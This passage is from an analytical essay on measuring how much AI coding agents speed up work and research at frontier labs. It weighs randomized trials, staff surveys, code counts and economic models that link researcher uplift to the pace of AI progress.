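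The 26% figure is a poor guide to gains at frontier labs. It comes from a tool that completed developers' code, whereas labs now use agents that can do whole tasks. The gains were also largest among less experienced developers, and the lab staff whose forecasts matter most are not beginners.

### Trials reported since spring 2026

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March with quantitative social scientists outside the company who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not post or submit more papers.

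Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the trial may have ended too early to detect an increase. Many people in the control group also used AI, so the two groups' habits differed only modestly. Of those offered Claude Code, 42% used AI for analysis and 34% for data cleaning, compared with 35% and 25% of the control group. The effect on someone who changed how they worked could therefore be considerably larger than 14%.

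Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey conducted before the trial, reported that people who already used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Researchers given access at random in the trial showed no such increase. The existing users may have had more practice, but a likely explanation is that productive researchers were quicker to adopt agents. An automated grader also gave higher quality scores to the work of voluntary adopters, but *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports no improvement in quality among those given access at random.

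Selection can therefore bias estimates of AI's benefit in either direction. It probably hid some of the benefit in METR's second trial, because enthusiasts stayed away. A simple comparison of users with non-users exaggerates the benefit, because enthusiasts already differ from everyone else. A lab risks the same exaggeration when it compares the output of its heaviest AI users with that of their colleagues.

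METR has since piloted a design that addresses several problems with its earlier studies. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which every participant had the same task of making a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could not hold tasks back, and none had to work without AI. METR limited each person to eight hours of active work, which excluded time spent waiting for an agent.

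In the pilot, people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This is a large gain from changing models, and the work resembles what engineers do at a frontier lab. But the task was well defined and had a clear score, conditions that suit AI particularly well. The pilot also provides no estimate of the speedup over working without AI.

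A natural experiment with the same model points the other way. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had been using it on GitHub with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers also did not visibly slow down when they lost the model. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension, and 5.2 after the suspension ended.

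Hua's measure could easily have missed a real speedup. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who wrote the code also merged it 95% of the time, so a merge rarely reflected anyone else's judgment of the work. Before Fable 5 came out, more than 90% of the group's pull requests were already being merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. The developers also lost access to Fable 5 after only three days, and the model they fell back on was stronger than the one in METR's comparison. Hua separately examined upgrades between other Claude models and found 2.4% more merged pull requests per week, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. This is better evidence against a sudden jump in output, but a developer who takes on bigger jobs with a better model may merge no more pull requests than before.

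### What carries over to the labs

Like the developers in METR's first trial, lab staff are experts who work on large, familiar codebases where much of the important knowledge is unwritten. But they now direct agents that can work for hours, often several at a time, and their companies build tools around the models. Much of their experimental code also never has to meet the standards of a public project. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a frontier lab in late 2026 from the 19% slowdown. METR's November assessment of Anthropic attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI, which would make little sense if the tools were still slowing people down.

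The gap between perceived and actual speed is harder to dismiss, because it concerns people's judgement as well as the tools. Developers in the first trial believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If lab staff overestimate by the same factor today, a reported doubling is really a gain of about a third, and the 12-fold uplift that people at Anthropic informally report is really about 8-fold. An error of this size could badly distort a forecast that depends on the exact speedup, but it could not turn a very large reported gain into a loss.

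There is no good reason to expect the factor to have stayed at 1.5. It may have shrunk, since a two-hour job is hard to mistake for a 20-hour one. Or it may have grown, because people who run several agents at once have trouble tracking their time, and many can no longer easily remember how long the work took by hand.

METR's later survey of technical workers separates speedup from the value of the work, but even an accurate estimate of one's own speedup can miss extra work for other people. METR's first trial timed the person doing the task, not the person reviewing it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They found that agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so output rose by less. AI help may also weaken developers' understanding. Anthropic's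 *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomized trial with 52 developers, reports lower comprehension scores among those who had AI help, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. Someone who delegates a task may feel the benefit at once but not notice the added review work or weaker understanding until much later.

A lab could measure its own perception gap by adapting METR's pilot. It would give staff the same research task, randomly assign them an older or newer model, and ask them to estimate how much of a difference the newer model made. Comparing their estimates with the measured difference would show how far to trust what they say about the rest of their work.

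## Surveys and code counts from inside the labs

Outsiders learn about the speedup inside frontier labs mostly from staff surveys and counts of code. Toner and colleagues describe the companies' releases of such evidence as patchy and voluntary. In August 2025, Anthropic staff reported a 50% gain in productivity. A year later, Anthropic's figure was a 45-fold rise in code per engineer. Much of the difference comes from comparing reported productivity with the amount of code, though AI also improved a great deal in that year.

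### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their daily work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. Their best models at the time of the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are weak by the standards of late 2026.

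More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, though some may have counted work they checked lightly and others only work they didn't check at all. In interviews, staff said they delegated work that was easy to verify, self-contained or boring. They kept the high-level thinking and anything that depended on taste, and they reported the smallest gains in design and planning. So in 2025, the people getting the most help with code did not claim to get as much help with deciding what to build.

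Respondents also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. This work included interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. If these percentages are shares of output, the new work makes up about 16% of everything respondents produced (27% of 59%). For an engineer who now produces 150 units of work instead of 100, about 24 units would be new tasks and 126 would be the kind of work they did before. Unless the new tasks are worth more than the old ones, the value of that engineer's output rose by between 26% and 50%.

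Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when Anthropic adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation. This figure does not depend on anyone's memory, and Anthropic says it roughly corroborates the survey. This support is limited because the survey included researchers as well as engineers, and the before-and-after comparison has no control group. Pull requests can also become smaller or less important. Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for "papercuts", minor annoyances that people usually leave alone, and such a fix can add a pull request to the count just as a major feature can.

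Anthropic acknowledged METR's finding that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. It replied that METR had linked the developers' slowdown to large, complicated projects and unwritten knowledge. Anthropic argued that its own staff avoid giving Claude such work and may have learned to delegate well, which METR's trial did not account for. But METR's developers were also free to work without AI where it wouldn't help, and they still slowed down. Anthropic's reply therefore holds only if its staff judge better than those developers where AI will help. They may well do so, given how much they use it, but the evidence that they delegate well comes from the staff themselves.

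The sample is another weakness. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal Slack channels and 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams. The responses were not anonymous, so employees were telling Anthropic how well its own product, Claude, works. Anthropic warns that this may have inflated the answers, and that people with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, were more likely to reply.

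The interviews also help explain how honest people can give very different estimates. Most respondents reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task and producing much more. Some reported spending a lot more time, because they had to clean up Claude's code or now persisted with problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic could not tell where the saved time went, though some may have gone into reviewing Claude's output.

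### Later polls

Anthropic's next estimates appeared in system cards, the documents a lab publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. METR notes that the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people each. According to a thread that wunan relayed on the forum LessWrong, heavy users in one Anthropic card reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3.

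In a group that small, a few people can produce most of the difference between those two figures. If 15 of 18 people say AI doubles their output and the other three say AI multiplies theirs by ten, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.3. Heavy users are also the staff most likely to benefit from AI, or to believe they do, so their answers are a poor guide to the whole company.

The thread's author suspected that the answers were inflated, because if they were accurate, progress was ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios, such as *AI 2027*. That was a fair reason for caution, but it is weaker now because METR's November assessment also found more acceleration than the AI Futures Project had thought likely. METR (2026) had a better objection to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions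 and framing.

By March 2026 Anthropic had run a larger poll, of 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have been working on regardless. This is a better question than one about productivity in general, because it should exclude most of the extra work that AI makes easy. Anthropic describes the method in section 2.3.5 of the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

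The question is still very hard to answer, because respondents had to imagine working without any AI, and some had hardly done so for months. One Anthropic employee said in the spring that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code themselves. Within a project that was going ahead anyway, people may also produce more tests, charts and side experiments than before, and count them all as output.

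Anthropic expects that the true figure in March was "somewhat lower" than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant, and because METR had found developers overestimating their gains. If staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be about 2.7. Anthropic still considers a severalfold gain plausible for a significant fraction of its technical staff.

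The difference matters for forecasts of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect advanced AI radically sooner. It also calls for credible measurements inside the labs, which it describes as hard but doable.

The figures from Anthropic's surveys rise from 1.5 in August 2025 to 2 and then 4 by March 2026. The increase is probably real, since the models had improved a lot. But Anthropic asked different people different questions, and the first survey gives an average while the last gives a median, so any estimate of how fast the figures rose is mostly guesswork.

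### Counting code

Code counts have the advantage of not requiring anyone to imagine a hypothetical. At Anthropic, the number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, so they have little reason to pad the count, but an agent may still write longer code than necessary.

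Later figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November as part of the process of selling its shares to the public. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that, according to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

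The two kinds of figure look odd when combined. The last column below shows the amount of code multiplied by the share not credited to Claude.

| Period | Code per engineer (2024 = 1) | Claude's share | Code not credited to Claude (2024 total = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | Low single digits | Almost 1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Over 80% in May | Up to 1.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 | Over 90% in September | About 4.5 at a 90% share |

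Engineers are surely not typing more code by hand than they did in 2024, let alone four times as much, so most of the code not credited to Claude must not be handwritten. Anthropic said in June that its method for crediting code to Claude had gaps, and that the uncredited lines included files that other software generated. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for uncredited code to fall back to its 2024 level. The published share therefore probably understates how much of the writing AI now does.

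The share of code written by AI is not a good measure of productivity. Engineers who write only a tenth of their code themselves are not necessarily ten times as productive, because people don't spend equal effort on every line and still have to specify and check what the agent writes. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. The share also stops being informative as it nears 100%, since from 90% it can rise by only ten more points, however much better the models become.

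The rise from 8 to 45 gives a stronger reason to distrust line counts. If both numbers measure the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. They may not, since Anthropic's June figure counts merged lines for a typical engineer, and the filing refers to code contributed per engineer. Useful output is unlikely to have grown that fast. METR estimated in November that the company's pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. Progress depends on more than code, so the two figures need not match, but a fivefold jump in three months is hard to reconcile with a doubling. More autonomous agents or a few enormous rewrites could explain much of the jump.

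Estimating productivity from line counts requires an assumption about what a line is worth. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the eightfold rise implies a researcher uplift above 2, but only if new code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. The new code may be less concise, since developers in METR's first trial wrote much more code with AI while taking longer to finish.

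Some of the additional code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a human would have taken four years. That is a very large speedup, but Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for four years. The fixes are worth whatever the errors were costing the company and its customers, which neither a line count nor the four-year estimate can measure.

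The filing's figures are probably accurate as counts, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. But no regulator has confirmed them, and the cover page warns that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not assessed the document's accuracy. Anthropic also has a reason to feature them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", having AI improve AI, and that the company says it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Investors who accept that plan will see a 45-fold increase in code as progress towards it.

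### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more relevant figure, estimating that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the estimate in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, alongside the company's proposals for tracking AI development. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

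The share of research and development led by AI is harder to inflate with wordy code than the share of lines written by AI, and it also covers work other than programming. But raters have to decide who led the work when a person chose the goal, an agent planned the steps and the person approved the result. A rater that credits the agent for the plan will produce a much higher figure than one that credits the person for the goal.

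Using Claude as the rater adds further uncertainty. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether coding sessions succeed, and by that measure the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Using Claude as the judge lets Anthropic assess far more sessions than people could read, but if Claude makes a subtle mistake that the user misses, another copy of Claude may miss it too. The same could happen when Claude rates research, where mistakes are often harder to notice.

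The rise from under 1% to 26% is easier to trust than either figure alone, provided that Anthropic kept the rater and its instructions the same. A rater that consistently overrates Claude somewhat would inflate both figures, but it could not easily produce so steep an increase.

Even a perfectly accurate rating of Claude's share would not show how much faster the company works. If people at a lab lead 100 projects, as they did before, and Claude leads another 35, Claude's share is 26% and the lab completes 35% more projects. If people instead lead only 74 and Claude leads 26, the share is the same but the total has not changed. The additional projects may also be ones that nobody would have bothered with before. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog made this objection, calling the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

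Anthropic presents the estimate as a way to show the public what is happening inside the labs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor such figures. If the evaluators also rated a sample of the work by hand, they could measure how far Claude's ratings differ from those of people with no stake in the result.

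### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI staff have also estimated their own speedup. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. The product shipped and had daily users, but the estimate again depends on imagining how long the work would have taken without AI. The team was also building something new, and had chosen from the outset to work in the way that suits agents best.

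OpenAI's September post on research acceleration relies more on records of activity. Fortune (2026) called it an "unusually granular picture" of how far one lab had automated its research. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that by mid-August the company's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures how much agents work rather than what they achieve, and a day spent on a dead end counts as much as a day spent solving the problem, so it doesn't show that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three colleagues.

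OpenAI separated these measures more clearly in a second post in November. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* treats agent use and how researchers divide their time as inputs, lines of code and experiments as outputs, and researchers' own views of AI as part of the research process. Separating inputs from outputs is useful because companies tend to report inputs as if they were results. Experiments are a better measure of output than lines of code because running them is part of doing research, though cheap experiments can be less informative than expensive ones.

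Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its research and development, and OpenAI says its agents worked 3.1 days for every day worked by a human. These figures are not directly comparable because neither can be converted into the other. They also cannot be applied to Google DeepMind, whose staff work with different models and tools.

Labs also have a commercial reason to withhold the most useful evidence. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor do the same, whereas a line count reveals very little. Outsiders may therefore keep getting more of the weaker evidence.

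### How other technical workers answer

METR surveyed 349 people between February and April 2026, around the time of Anthropic's poll of researchers. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about the value of their work in three ways, and separately about speed. The median answers for value were between 1.4 and 2, and the median for speed was 3.

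METR asked three questions about value. The first was how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR designed it to mirror the first, so someone who would have needed two months should have answered one half. But answers to the two questions implied noticeably different estimates, which surprised METR. So some of the error in such surveys arises because people cannot answer the question consistently, even if they are not too optimistic about AI.

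Lab staff's answers were not much higher than those of other technical workers. Anthropic's researchers reported a median of 4 for output on projects they would have worked on anyway, and METR's respondents reported 3 for speed. Anthropic's staff also had Mythos Preview, a stronger model than most outsiders could use, which might explain the whole difference. The surveys give little reason to think that people at a frontier lab exaggerate more than other technical workers, though both groups could be exaggerating.

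METR's sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and it recruited others through X and its staff's professional networks. Those who replied may have thought more about AI than most or had unusual views of it. Respondents who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains, but enthusiasm for AI could explain both their greater use and the gains they reported.

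METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any subgroup. One possible explanation is that they know about the gap between perceived and actual speed. METR also considers that they may have overcorrected for this gap, may do different work, or may be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most.

METR looked closely at the seven respondents who reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions, to see whether such large claims held up.

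- For two of them, METR could look at public results of the work. It was confident that both had overstated the gain.
- Two more described abilities that did not match METR's sense of what agents could do.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity rather than greater value.
- For the remaining two, METR had too little information to judge.

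None of the seven claims held up as a clear tenfold increase in value, so people should be wary when an individual engineer announces such a gain. This result is less informative about the median, because people who badly misunderstand a question are likely to give extreme answers. METR thinks the high averages it found could be right, but suspects that people would give lower figures if they thought about the question longer.

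METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. That is consistent with a belief in large gains, but METR considers it weak evidence because some people offered more than they earn, and because the employer, rather than the worker, usually gets the value of extra output.

### Asking better questions

METR first advises the labs to define exactly what they want to measure and to ask about value rather than speed. It suspects that Anthropic's respondents were thinking of the tasks they do now rather than those they would have done without AI, which would have led them to overestimate AI's effect.

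The overestimate can be very large. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the rest of the week's work. Without AI, the same work would have taken 3.9 weeks (0.9 plus 3), so the academic can truthfully report being almost four times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth little more than it would have been without AI. METR had expected many such cases and was surprised that its speed and value figures were not further apart.

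It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased, about the people they oversee or study. Managers see whether projects finish sooner, but those at a lab may have promised results that depend on AI working well. The outside experts in METR's first trial also overestimated the benefit of AI by more than the developers did, so people further from the work are not necessarily more accurate. Managers' answers would be most useful alongside those of their staff, since a large disagreement would show that at least one group was wrong.

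Surveying the same people again would provide another check. METR's respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 by March 2027. If they report 4 next spring, they will have underestimated how fast their own gains would grow, or the way they judge those gains will have changed. METR would also like someone to use its questions inside the major labs. That would allow a much fairer comparison between lab staff and everyone else than comparing its survey with Anthropic's poll. The commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders could write the survey for the labs to run, since the labs might not have run one partly because they lacked time and good questions.

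METR (2026) has tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of work with coding agents instead of surveys, using a language model to assess how long the same work would take without AI. The estimate leaves out failed and abandoned work, time spent managing the agents, and trivial bugs that an experienced engineer would not have made. Those exclusions remove much of what inflates a line count. But METR says that judging how long work would have taken by hand is difficult even for people who know the full context. The method also covers only tasks that someone chose to give to an agent, so the website would still look like an enormous saving.

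METR points out that even accurate estimates for individuals would leave out research that agents do on their own and changes in how the company organises its work.

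## Economic models that link more code to faster research

People who gain equally from AI can report very different speedups, depending on which tasks they have in mind. For the engineer whose pull requests became five times as fast, METR calculates an uplift of 67% on the tasks in a workday before AI, 200% on the tasks in a workday with AI, and 124% in the value of the work. The value uplift lies between the other two as long as people divide their time sensibly.

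The figures differ less when AI saves less time. In METR's simplest example, documents and pull requests each take an hour, and AI halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still splits an eight-hour day evenly, so the day's output goes from four of each to four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work now takes six hours, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. Value, again the square root of documents times pull requests, rises by 41%.

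Economists have the same problem when prices change. If fares fall, a family that used to fly once a year might start flying every month. Valuing all those flights at the old fares overstates the family's gain, because it would never have bought them at those prices. Counting only the savings on the one flight it used to take understates the gain, because the extra flights also benefit the family. In the same way, uplift on new tasks overstates the gain and uplift on old tasks understates it. The gap between the two is widest when people take on many Cadillac tasks.

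A study of time saved on existing tasks can accidentally include new ones. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They took standard lists of the tasks in each occupation, found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of this work, and applied the 80% time saving they had estimated from chats. METR thinks the result is probably too high. A translator may save 80% of the time on the paragraphs they give to Claude, but they might not have translated those paragraphs otherwise, and the rest of the job may be no faster.

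The ordering of the three measures can fail if people misjudge where AI helps. Suppose AI increases the time an engineer takes on each pull request from an hour to an hour and a quarter, but the engineer believes it saves time and moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. The engineer now produces two documents and 4.8 pull requests a day, and the value of the day's work has fallen by 23%. The loss is only 11% when measured on old tasks and 15% when measured on new tasks. METR gives other reasons, for example that people may spend time learning a tool that will help them later, and that there is no natural way to divide a day into tasks.

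Uplift on old tasks follows Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the engineer with one-hour pull requests, p is a half and s is 2, which gives a speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33. If the agent wrote pull requests instantly, the speedup would only reach 2, because the documents would take as long as before. But Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. A researcher who can get code with almost no effort may test five versions of an idea instead of choosing one, and the extra tests may have some value.

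### From code to a researcher's output

Kwa tries to estimate how much the extra code increases research output, starting from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code. The simplest version of the calculation uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard tool in economics. It raises the quantity of code and the quantity of all other work each to a power equal to its share of working time before AI, then multiplies the results. If other work stays constant and code increases by a factor of M, research output increases by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times as much code gives a researcher uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

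The assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding is a guess, roughly the median of what people told Kwa was reasonable. The uplift depends heavily on this share. It is 1.9 if they spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

Cobb–Douglas also includes an assumption about how well code can substitute for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs people use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero because extra left shoes are useless, while butter and margarine have a high σ because people can easily replace one with the other. Cobb–Douglas sets σ to exactly 1, but nobody knows the true value for coding and the rest of research.

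Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general function. If g is the speedup per hour of coding and U is researcher uplift, then

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M fixed at 8 and β at a half, each value of σ implies a particular coding speedup and division of time.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
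|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. An eightfold rise in their code output would then require an enormous speedup in coding, which would free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup can explain the same rise. Kwa doubts that coding is more than 23 times as fast as before or that Anthropic's contributors now spend less than 17% of their time on it, which would rule out values of σ below 0.5.

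This stability is partly luck, because σ has almost no effect when M is near e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure was 8. With the 45-fold rise that Anthropic later reported, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12 if σ is 2. The method therefore gives a fairly firm estimate for the spring but almost none for the autumn, even if every line of the new code is as useful as the old.

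AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code that an expensive training run depends on. Kwa's next version of the model divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds, treats them as poor substitutes for each other, and sets the speedup for high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If low-stakes work took half of all coding time before AI, it is now about 23 times as fast, and high-stakes work is 2.8 times as fast. The number of lines still rises eightfold, but the value of the code rises only about sixfold. Researcher uplift is 2.5, and it stays between 2.3 and 2.7 if low-stakes work took anywhere from 30% to 90% of coding time before AI.

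All these versions count a new line as equal to an old line of the same kind, but the new code may be wordier, using more lines to do the same work. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Their pull requests added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, the middle of that range, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. Even if that whole early rise were padding, a 3.2-fold increase would remain, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.8.

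Some of the code may do something new but barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The model already accounts for some of this by treating each extra unit of code as worth less than the one before. To bring the uplift below 2, such code would have to be very common and worth perhaps 5–20% as much as normal code. Kwa argues that such code can't be completely worthless. If AI makes a job 25 times faster and a sensible person still spends an hour on it, the result should be worth at least a twenty-fifth of what 25 hours of ordinary coding would have produced.

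That reply, like the rest of the model, assumes that people allocate their time sensibly, which I think is the model's weakest assumption. Coding with agents can be fun, and people may do too much of it. If researchers code five times as fast as before and raise coding from half of their time to 80%, they will produce eight times as much code but only 40% as much of everything else. If σ is 1, their output rises by a factor of 1.8, whereas Kwa's simple formula would give 2.8 and keeping their old schedule would have given 2.2. Line counts therefore partly share the problem with surveys. People who overestimate how much AI helps them may write more code as a result, and the higher count will seem to confirm their belief.

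Nate Rush of METR, who worked on its developer trials, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from one metric. Rush reckons that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains after adjusting for that has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also worries that Anthropic averages over everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding.

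The speedup could also be higher, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. A speedup of just 1.3 on other work would raise the 2.8 figure to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in March and well above the 1.55 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed in April.

### From researchers to AI progress

A lab whose researchers all become 2.8 times as productive will not progress 2.8 times as fast, because its computing power has not grown to match. Greenblatt estimates that the speed of algorithmic research, the search for better methods and software, is roughly proportional to

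labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays constant, an uplift of 2.8 makes this research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 doubles its speed. Kwa uses both figures.

They also leave out the step from algorithmic progress to overall AI progress. Greenblatt attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not make larger. A 1.8-fold speedup in algorithmic progress therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.5 (two-thirds of 1.8, plus one-third). To double the pace of overall progress, researchers would need an uplift of 5.3.

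The exponents are rough guesses, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible.

| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic research at an uplift of 2.8 | Overall AI progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.7 for labour, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in the wider economy. For AI labs, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a lab spends its budget efficiently, the exponent on each input equals its share of spending, which would put labour near the bottom of Greenblatt's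 range. Even if the lab is not efficient, the shares still show what its managers believe. Whatever a lab's staff say about coding agents, managers who spend most of their research money on chips evidently do not think that labour is all that matters.

Estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling vary even more than the table suggests. Cotra estimates around tenfold, and Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eightfold. In April, Anthropic said a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which would be about 40-fold if it meant the fourfold gain in its staff survey. Greenblatt is very sceptical of a figure that high, which would correspond to an exponent on labour of only about 0.25.

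Greenblatt's formula applies to researchers who do everything faster. Hiring several times as many researchers would help much less than making each one several times faster, because they duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. Running ten agents at once is more like having a bigger team than like working faster, so counting the agents would overstate the gain.

Greenblatt argued in 2025 that faster engineering alone would speed up AI progress only modestly. Doubling engineering speed would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, Greenblatt estimated, and quadrupling it would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, even with somewhat generous assumptions. Greenblatt also predicted that engineering would change dramatically well before AI research was automated, and that some lab employees would wrongly take this change as a sign that automated research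 was months away.

Amodei, at least, does not seem to have made the simple version of that mistake. In February 2026, he told Patel that coding models gave a total speedup of 15–20%. In the latest full quarter before then, Anthropic's code output was 2.5 times its old level. Kwa's simple formula converts that increase into a researcher uplift of 1.6, and Greenblatt's converts that uplift into 19% faster progress. Amodei did not explain his figure, so the match may be a coincidence, but his figure is about what a careful person would have inferred from the code output.

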